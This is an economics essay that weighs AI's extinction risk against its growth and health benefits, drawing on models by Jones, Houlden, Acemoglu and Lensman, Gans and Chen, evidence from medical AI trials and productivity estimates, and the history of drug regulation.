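Utility, *u*(*c*), measures how good a year of life is at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. The best *T* makes survival times utility, e<sup>−*dT*</sup> × *u*(*c*), as large as possible. Running the AI slightly longer adds utility at the rate *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more dollar, and loses it at the rate *d* × *u*(*c*). People should stop when the two are equal:

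*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*d*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at six for the average American today. If the life of a person with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times average consumption of about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them.

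With *g* = 10% and *d* = 1%, people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on their risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption is 1, *u* = 6 + ln *c*, and the rule becomes 6 + ln *c* = 10. Consumption therefore grows by a factor of e<sup>4</sup>, about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is 33%.

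At γ = 2, *u* = 7 − 1/*c* and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1. The rule becomes 7*c* − 1 = 10, so people stop when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction over that period. Both results match the paper's. The table also includes Jones's figures for γ = 3 and a new calculation for γ = 1.5.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption at the end | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
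|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The answer also changes abruptly at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. At *d* = 2%, *g*/*d* is only 5 and a year of life is already worth six years of consumption, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever their risk aversion. Jones says his two values for the risk are "completely made up", and experts' estimates differ by far more than those two values do.

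### Why risk aversion matters so much

With log utility, a tenfold rise in income lifts the value of a year from 6 to 8.3, and that value has no upper limit. At γ = 2, the same rise lifts it from 6 to 6.9, and infinite wealth couldn't lift it above 7. In that case, people who already live well have little to gain from being richer but would lose everything if AI killed them.

As Bostrom also argues, poorer people should accept more risk, provided that the gains reach them. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Jones also worries that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person does, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*

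The upper limit on utility may not be fixed, since new inventions may raise it as well as bring people closer to it. The richest person in 1800, for example, could not have bought antibiotics at any price. If AI invents goods that nobody can buy today, the results for γ = 2 are too cautious.

### What changes if AI also saves lives

In a second model, people either launch AI permanently or never launch it, and all the extinction risk comes at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. "Infinite income" is the extreme case where AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

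| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the model, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth to anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. The model discounts the future by 2% a year, half of which reflects the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That gain justifies a 25% risk of losing everything.

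Like Bostrom's now-or-never test, these limits don't show whether to wait. Adding a year of ordinary 2% growth before the launch lets Jones's formulas address that question too. For a starting risk of 4%, which is about Barnett's estimate, the next table shows how much the year's delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves deaths |
|---|---|---|
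| 1 | 0.66 points | 1.07 points |
| 2 | 0.12 points | 0.58 points |

At γ = 2, lost income is a weak argument against a short delay, and lost cures are a much stronger one. The 0.58 points are close to the 0.5 that the break-even formula requires when half of all deaths are preventable and the death rate is 1%. Lost income accounts for most of the remaining 0.08.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the infinite-income case at γ = 2, nearly eliminating discounting lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect deaths, because the future lost to extinction then counts for more. If AI halves deaths, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. But Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. In a simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies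 a risk of up to 50%.

How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on the value placed on a larger population. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) tried four ways of counting that value and got acceptable risks from 8% to 52%.

### Safety research during a pause

Jones's main models leave out safety research, although he says it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. In his simple model, making AI safer can raise the total chance of extinction because it becomes optimal to run the AI for longer. If research halves the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, people with log utility should run it for 140 years instead of 40, and their total chance of extinction rises from 33% to 50%. At γ = 2 the chance rises only from 4.4% to 5.3%, because people value further growth less.

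Tom Houlden extends the model in a post for effective altruists, also called *The AI Dilemma*. He first allows ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off, which makes running it less attractive. In a case close to log utility, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause before launching an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. He assumes the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. He finds that the pause raises welfare only if extra income keeps much of its value and either people discount the future lightly or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the value of the future rises by 3.27%.

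Houlden also looks for the ideal length of a pause, assuming the yearly risk falls by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause would reduce a 1% yearly risk to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would reduce it to 0.27%. The original results favoured a pause only if safety improved quickly and people either kept valuing extra income or discounted the future lightly. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code. It had selected pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, without checking whether a very different length was better. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the first version missed, so the original results are poor evidence against pausing.

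### How much to spend on safety

People could also reduce the risk by paying for more safety research, which need not delay cures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that would kill roughly 0.3% of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

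Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, γ = 2 and no concern for future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. He finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them.

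The baseline result of 15.8% of GDP looks much too high. Spending that much for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations in Jones's March 2025 draft seem to weigh ten years of spending against only one year of consumption. With that corrected, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is the right level for a 10% risk. People who think the danger is that large can still use Jones's argument, but it doesn't work for a 1% risk unless safety spending is more effective than he assumes.

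In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, slides for an October 2025 talk, Jones (2025) calls a smaller budget of $100 billion, or a third of 1% of American GDP, easy to justify. That sum would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even if the odds of doom are as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. This figure assumes the risk would be eliminated entirely, which nobody knows how to do.

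Jones now works for a company with a stake in these questions, though he wrote both papers before he took the job. He went on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. He also co-leads that task force on productivity and jobs with Marc Andreessen and others. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that some observers worry about corporate backing distorting economists' work.

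### Waiting to learn whether AI is dangerous

Jones's models assume that people know the risk from the start, but *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that nobody knows at first whether a new technology is dangerous. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or adopt the new one, which improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster comes at some unknown date and harms every sector that uses it. The harm is worse if the technology has become more powerful by then, and some sectors can't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

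A sector should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain > chance of disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

The surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. Suppose that the new technology makes a sector 20% more productive today. If it is dangerous, there is a 5% chance of disaster each year, the damage would be one and a half times what the technology produces, and there is an even chance that the sector can't switch back. People discount the future at 5% a year, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 3% a year, the sector should adopt it once the chance that it is dangerous falls below about 13%. If it improves by 4% a year, the sector should wait until that chance is below 9%. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper.)

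Faster improvement can strengthen the case for delaying a new technology. It makes a later disaster worse, and it shifts more of the technology's value into the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of that value. This result can fail in the early years, because a technology that improves faster also surpasses the old one sooner. The result also depends on the damage being large and partly irreversible.

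Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax on each sector's use can correct this. A ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low can also correct it, but less precisely. These results support rules on particular uses more than limits on training, because in the model the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it.

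### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that some harms may appear only when people use AI in the real world. In that case, people may learn nothing from a delay.

Suppose an AI tool brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods but would also do damage worth 4 in each if it turned out to be harmful. If the regulator can't learn from the first period, it should allow the tool only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If one period of full use would reveal any harm and the regulator could then withdraw the tool, the threshold rises to 39%, assuming the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Between 25% and 39%, the tool has an expected loss in the first period, but the expected benefit of keeping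 it for the second if it proves safe is larger.

Early use of an AI tool has no advantage for learning about its harm if researchers can find that harm in a laboratory. If nobody can withdraw the tool once it is in use, an optimistic regulator should adopt it more slowly than they would if they expected to learn nothing about its harm, while a pessimistic one may still want a small trial.

Gans's argument works well for job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are its main concerns, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. Developers can learn about some of the dangers of frontier models before release. OpenAI did so in a test, but that test reached beyond the laboratory and led to the attack on Hugging Face.

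### Growing through a dangerous period

Jones describes another argument for speed, from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's 2024 manuscript *Existential Risk and Growth*. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on protection. Faster growth could end that period sooner.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.2% a year until incomes double, when people can afford to remove the danger. At 2% growth, incomes take 35 years to double, and the total risk is 6.7%. At 10% growth, they take seven years, and the total risk is 1.4%.

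But growing five times as fast helps only if it raises the yearly risk less than fivefold. Faster growth may barely affect the risk from ageing nuclear arsenals, but if the risk comes from the AI that produces the growth, speeding up could easily raise it more than fivefold, especially if safety research can't keep pace. The argument is therefore much stronger for growth in general than for faster frontier AI. It also supports spending more on protection today, which could shorten the dangerous period without making AI more powerful.

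### People who own no share of AI

These models mostly treat society as a single group, but AI could raise total income and still make many people poorer. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), households might rationally block a development that benefits society overall. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from an outline.

In Chen's main example, an AI breakthrough raises total income by half. An ordinary household has a 70% chance that its income more than doubles and a 30% chance that it falls by a quarter because the owners of AI take so much of the gain. A very cautious household (γ = 10) would permanently give up 1% of its income to stop the breakthrough. If it could buy a share in the private AI companies, its income would rise by half in either case, and it would no longer want to stop the breakthrough. It can buy publicly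 traded AI stocks, but these protect it only partly.

Chen warns that the proposition behind this result is wrong as written, because it holds only if there is no risk of extinction. The result also requires more risk aversion than Jones assumes. With no extinction risk and no cost of blocking AI, the household rejects the gamble only if its risk aversion, γ, is above about 5.

Giving households a share in AI, or promising to tax its owners and pay compensation, would deal with this fear better than a slowdown. Chen notes that redistribution normally wastes some money, but even a wasteful programme could leave everyone better off after a large enough jump in output.

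### The assumptions that drive the results

These models assume, rather than estimate, how dangerous AI is and how quickly research could make it safer. Their results also depend on the assumptions in this table.

| Model | Result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, simple model | Accept a 33% or a 4% risk | How quickly extra income loses its value |
| Jones, second model | Accept a risk of over 25% | AI halves the death rate, and the alternative is never using it |
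| Houlden | A pause can raise welfare | Safety improves during the pause |
| Jones on spending | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year | One year of consumption set against ten years of spending |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adopt faster-improving technology more slowly | Damage grows with the technology and is partly irreversible |
| Gans | Adopt sooner in order to learn | Harms appear only in use, and people can reverse adoption |
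| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Grow faster to escape danger | Growth shortens the danger more than it increases it |
| Chen | Households block beneficial AI | They are very cautious and can't buy a share of private AI companies |

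## How large AI's benefits are and how soon they arrive

In his model, Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, but no trial has come close to such a result. So far AI has mostly helped doctors do familiar work somewhat better.

### What trials have measured

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and most then went to a single radiologist. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure deaths,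 and some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed anyone.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a 2025 study of a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. The tool used an OpenAI model, so OpenAI was helping to evaluate its own model. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients did not clearly benefit. Afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

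Rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI both chose the biological target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, tested it on 71 patients in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the trial was very small and short. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists found with physics simulations and machine learning, is further along in testing. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Psoriasis rarely kills, so the benefit would be in quality of life.

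These results imply that AI-supported screening would prevent few deaths. Breast cancer kills about 670,000 people a year, or 1% of all deaths. If AI-supported screening cut that number by 5% worldwide, which nobody has shown it can do, it would prevent about 33,000 deaths a year, or 0.05% of all deaths.

### What the economy has gained

Companies are spending heavily on AI, but spending is a cost and a poor measure of how much better off people are. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect was small because roughly three-quarters of the extra investment went on imports. Including the accompanying stock market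 boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

Both figures cover extra demand, such as construction work and shareholders' spending, but not any gain in productivity. Furman sees signs of such a gain, which he calls "debatable and not large".

The same model suggests that if the boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, well short of a recession. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) explains that simply subtracting AI's contribution to growth exaggerates the damage, because the workers and materials now used for AI would not otherwise sit idle. This fits Furman's data, in which private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1% since 2023–24.

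Economists disagree about how much AI has raised productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far. They attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI, and report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who is more hopeful, estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, and thinks AI contributed. The Decoder cautions that the data are noisy and causation is hard to prove.

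GDP also misses much of the value people get from free or cheap chatbots. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI, the value they get beyond what they pay, at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asks people whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 users wanted $124.50 on average, but half would have accepted about $11, so a small group of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total estimated value. That total may be too low, because 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation counts each of them at no more than that.

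The estimate may also be too high, since nobody in the survey actually had to give anything up. A quarter of the users surveyed said they had a paid subscription, which would be about 14% of working-age adults. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) examined card payments by 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9% paid for a major AI service. Employers may pay for some of the other subscriptions, but the survey probably reached unusually keen users.

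At $10 million per life, $183 billion equals the value of about 18,000 lives. Lowering Americans' risk of dying by about 0.005 percentage points would therefore make up for losing every chatbot for a year. A frontier slowdown would not take away existing chatbots, so almost all the benefits it gives up are future ones.

### Weak links

To forecast those future gains, Jones starts from the idea that a process is limited by its weakest link. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to reach patients, three for design and nine for everything else. If AI made the design instant, the drug would still take nine years. A company that developed one drug after another would produce at most a third more drugs in the same time.

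*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the whole economy behaves in a similar way. People today have about 100 million times the computing power they had in the early 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

Let *s* be the share of the economy's income that goes to tasks AI can take over, and suppose that AI does unlimited amounts of them for nothing. Output then grows by a factor of

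[1/(1 − *s*)]<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the rest. In the drug example, *s* = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, so the formula gives 1.33. The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

| Share of the economy AI takes over | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.2 |
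|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.005 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.19 times |
| 85% | 6.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times |

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so Jones tells audiences that infinite software would make the country just 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of his examples, in which GDP rises by only 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. That matches the table at σ = 0.2, while at σ = 0.5 GDP would double. In both cases, the largest gains come when AI takes over the last few tasks.

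Jones and Tonetti built a fuller model, in which automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and in 2060 it is 19% higher. In a much faster scenario, where every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts even earlier automation, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

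AI could bring a large benefit even if growth rises only modestly. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without those inventions, and that AI may be the next one needed to keep it at 2%. If so, delaying AI would make people poorer than they expect to be.

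Weak links also lead Jones to expect some of AI's dangers to arrive before most of its gains. The gains depend on improving nearly every link, but an attacker can do harm by breaking just one, such as the financial system's software or a laboratory's security.

### Low forecasts and the progress of 2026

The best-known low forecast is Daron Acemoglu's, which Riley used to argue against regulation. Acemoglu predicts that AI will raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.71% over ten years. In a set of slides, Collis, who co-wrote the chatbot survey, compares this with forecasts of half a percentage point a year from the economist Tyler Cowen and one and a half points a year from Goldman Sachs.

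If AI arrives a year later, people lose roughly one year of the gain. The next table converts that loss into the reduction in an American's risk of death that would be worth the same amount, assuming an income of $85,000 per person and a value of $10 million per life.

| Forecast | Gain after ten years | One year of that gain, per person | Equivalent fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% | $600 | 0.006 points |
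| Cowen | 5% | $4,400 | 0.04 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 16% | $13,600 | 0.14 points |

Acemoglu's number is the product of two estimates he made in 2024. He estimated that companies could profitably hand about 4.6% of the economy's work to AI within a decade, and that doing so would cut the cost of that work by about 15%. The first estimate now looks too low. In June 2024, AI had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 11 minutes. By the middle of 2026, it had the same chance on tasks that take about 12 hours, according to figures from the evaluation group METR cited by Jones. If the share of work rose from 4.6% to 20%, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of about 3%.

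His method also leaves out most of what AI might discover. In 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had worked on for generations. Carollo and colleagues mention it as an example of AI speeding up research, which could raise growth for many years in a way that counting automated tasks would miss.

Mathematics, though, has unusually few bottlenecks. A computer can check a proof in hours, and a proof, unlike a drug, doesn't have to be manufactured or accepted by patients. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, expects the physical parts of science to advance less than the digital parts by 2030. Ordinary office work has obstacles too. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models, including two of the strongest available, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects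 of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

The progress of 2026 is therefore strong evidence against Acemoglu's figure for software and research, but weaker evidence about hospitals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect its effects to take decades because institutions change slowly, and a faster model alone does not refute that.

### From an idea to a patient

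Amodei's five-to-ten-year timeline for curing most major diseases would end between 2031 and 2036. The table lists the steps a typical new drug goes through and roughly how long they take, to show how much of the process AI would have to shorten.

| Step | Usual time | What AI changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3 years or more | Can halve it |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and on animals | 1 year | Predicts some problems early |
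| Trials in people | 6 years or more | Helps find patients and handle data |
| Approval | 1 year | Speeds up some paperwork |
| Manufacture, payment and delivery | 1 year to decades | Very little |

Insilico began the rentosertib project in 2019. The project went from the start of the search for a target to a candidate molecule in about 18 months, and reached its first human trial within 30 months. Development then continued at a more typical pace, and results from 71 patients appeared in 2025.

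A larger trial will probably have to follow patients for a year, because it takes that long to see whether a drug slows the scarring. Boehringer Ingelheim's nerandomilast, a drug for the same disease, needed a final trial of 1,177 people. About three years passed between the start of that trial and American approval in October 2025. On the usual timetable, a drug designed in 2028 would reach patients in about 2037, just after Amodei's ten years end.

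Amodei argued in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect the effect. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, went from design to use in less than a year. But a vaccine trial during a pandemic produces results quickly because infections are common. No one-year trial can show that a drug prevents dementia over ten years, however well the drug works.

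AI could also help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, even if trials take just as long. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so raising that to one in five would double the number of new treatments. The early evidence is mixed. In a 2024 review, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that drugs discovered with AI passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety, 80–90% of the time, well above the usual rate. Only ten drugs were counted at the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, and about 40% of them passed, which is about the usual rate.

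Getting treatments to patients may be the hardest step to speed up. Cheap pills for high blood pressure have existed for decades, but the World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that only about one in five of the 1.4 billion people with the condition had it under control. A new cure for heart disease would face the same shortages of clinics, money and regular check-ups.

### A slower frontier or a ban on medical AI

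Suppose only next year's model can find a certain cure. If that model comes a year late, patients get the cure a year late, whether clinical trials take two years or ten. A slowdown does less harm if people or existing models could have found the cure anyway. It also does less harm if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, because a year with fewer new ideas would then mostly shorten the backlog.

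This makes a one-year slowdown at the frontier very different from a one-year ban on medical uses of AI. Suppose designing a drug takes 18 months with today's models and three years without AI, and a model due in a year would double the speed of the remaining work. The design would then normally take 15 months. If the new model comes a year late, the design takes 18 months, a delay of three months. Under the ban, designers work by hand for the first year and finish a third of the job, then complete the rest with the new model in six months, so they also finish three months late.

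| Treatment | One-year frontier slowdown | One-year ban on medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI screening already in hospitals | No delay | 12 months |
| Drug already in human trials | Almost none | Almost none |
| Drug that today's AI can help design | 3 months | 3 months |
| Cure that only later models could find | 12 months | None, if they arrive after the ban ends |

The average delay in treatment depends on where AI's benefits will come from. Suppose that half of the lives AI could save depend on cures only later models could find, a quarter on drugs that today's AI can help design, and a quarter on tools that hospitals already have. A one-year frontier slowdown would then delay treatment by nearly seven months on average, and a one-year medical ban by just under four. If half of the lives depended on existing tools and a quarter on later models, the slowdown would delay treatment by just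 under four months and the ban by nearly seven.

A frontier slowdown would do most of its damage in the 2030s, when the delayed cures reached patients. Governments could recover part of the lost time by funding more trials in the meantime. If the mammography results are a guide, a ban would immediately leave radiologists with nearly twice as many scans to read.

### What would keep spreading

Existing models would still have many unexplored uses during a frontier slowdown. Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that perhaps a tenth of companies had worked out how to get large gains from AI. Even if models stopped improving, he said, people could gain more from them, because they were using only a small part of what the models could already do. He expects AI to help lift annual productivity growth from about 1.5% to 2.5%, far below the 10% that some in Silicon Valley predict.

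Falling prices would help too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level has just become possible, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold a year. The slower rate is the better guide to what would happen if the best models stopped improving, because no new levels would be reached and the existing ones would get older. At that rate, the computing for a medical consultation that costs a dollar today would cost 21 cents after a year and less than five cents after two. A clinic that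 can't afford the best model now could probably afford the same quality after a short pause.

Even a 4.7-fold fall in cost may be too optimistic for a slowdown, because developers often make cheap models by training them on the outputs of expensive ones, and Epoch measured the fall while expensive models were improving fast. One reader of the summary pointed out that the cost of a test answer also leaves out repeated attempts, checking and the person who signs off the result. In a clinic, those may cost far more than the computing. Cheaper AI spreads benefits fastest where nobody needs to check the answer, but in medicine someone usually does.

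### The share of deaths AI could prevent

The trials can't determine *a*, the share of deaths that AI in full use would prevent, but the history of medicine gives a rough idea of its size. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates that the world's age-adjusted death rate fell by 67% between 1950 and 2023, or about 1.5% a year. The table shows how much lower death rates would be if AI sped up that decline for ten years.

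The last two columns show the results of the break-even formula for these values. One is for a year's delay to all of AI's health benefits. The other is for a one-year frontier slowdown that delays treatment by nearly seven months on average, as in the example above.

| Effect of AI on medical progress | *a* after ten years | Break-even, everything delayed | Break-even, frontier slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
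| A tenth faster | 1.5% | 0.011 points | 0.006 points |
| Twice as fast | 14% | 0.11 points | 0.06 points |
| Fifty years of progress in ten | 45% | 0.34 points | 0.19 points |

The last row is close to Amodei's forecast, in a 2024 essay, that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Nearly all of that progress would have to come from later models, so if the forecast is right, the loss from a frontier slowdown is closer to 0.34 points than 0.19.

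A plausible range for *a* is therefore about 1% to 45%, with 15% as a reasonable middle value. Much of the decline since 1950 came from clean water, vaccines, higher incomes and less smoking, where the obstacle was usually delivery rather than knowledge. This supports a value in the lower half of the range. AI's rapid progress in 2026 supports a value in the upper half, because research in mathematics that seemed decades away took months.

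The range covers roughly the first decade. If AI doubled the pace of medical progress for thirty years, *a* would reach 36%, although many people alive today would have died by then. Barnett's value of 100% is far above the range because it includes a cure for ageing.

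## What restricting earlier technologies cost and prevented

Estimates of how many deaths AI could prevent are forecasts, but economists have tried to work out what people lost when governments restricted many earlier technologies.

A regulator can go wrong in two ways, by blocking a product that would have done good or by admitting one that does harm. Suppose that a new product would save *B* lives if it is sound and cost *H* lives if it is harmful. Admitting it saves lives on average if the chance that it is harmful is below

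*B* / (*B* + *H*)

The highest acceptable probability of harm is 50% if the possible harm equals the possible benefit, but 1% if the harm would be 99 times as large. Any single standard of proof will therefore be too strict for some products and too lax for others.

By convention, a useless drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing an American drug trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They found that the best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

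### The 1962 drug law

In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also removed the deadline for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on them. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

Peltzman fitted a model to pre-law data on prescriptions and spending on doctors. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law. He used prices and sales to estimate how much more the missing drugs would have been worth to patients than they would have cost. After subtracting what the law saved people from wasting on useless drugs, he put the net loss at $330–400 million a year, comparable to a tax of 5–10% on prescriptions.

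Peltzman thought the waste on ineffective drugs was small because new drugs kept their market share for four years, and he expected doctors to abandon any that didn't work. But many patients recover whatever they take, so a doctor can easily keep trusting a useless drug. When the FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962, it judged roughly 1,050 of them ineffective. Peltzman's estimates mostly leave out combinations of existing drugs, which were a large part of the problem.

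He also attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the law, but Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that the easier discoveries may have been running out and that doctors and companies had become warier of new drugs. They compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American decline had matched Britain's, American companies would have discovered about twice as many drugs per dollar. Their fuller analysis suggests that the law made each new drug 2.3 times as expensive to develop. The law's effect was therefore large, even though research was getting harder in both countries.

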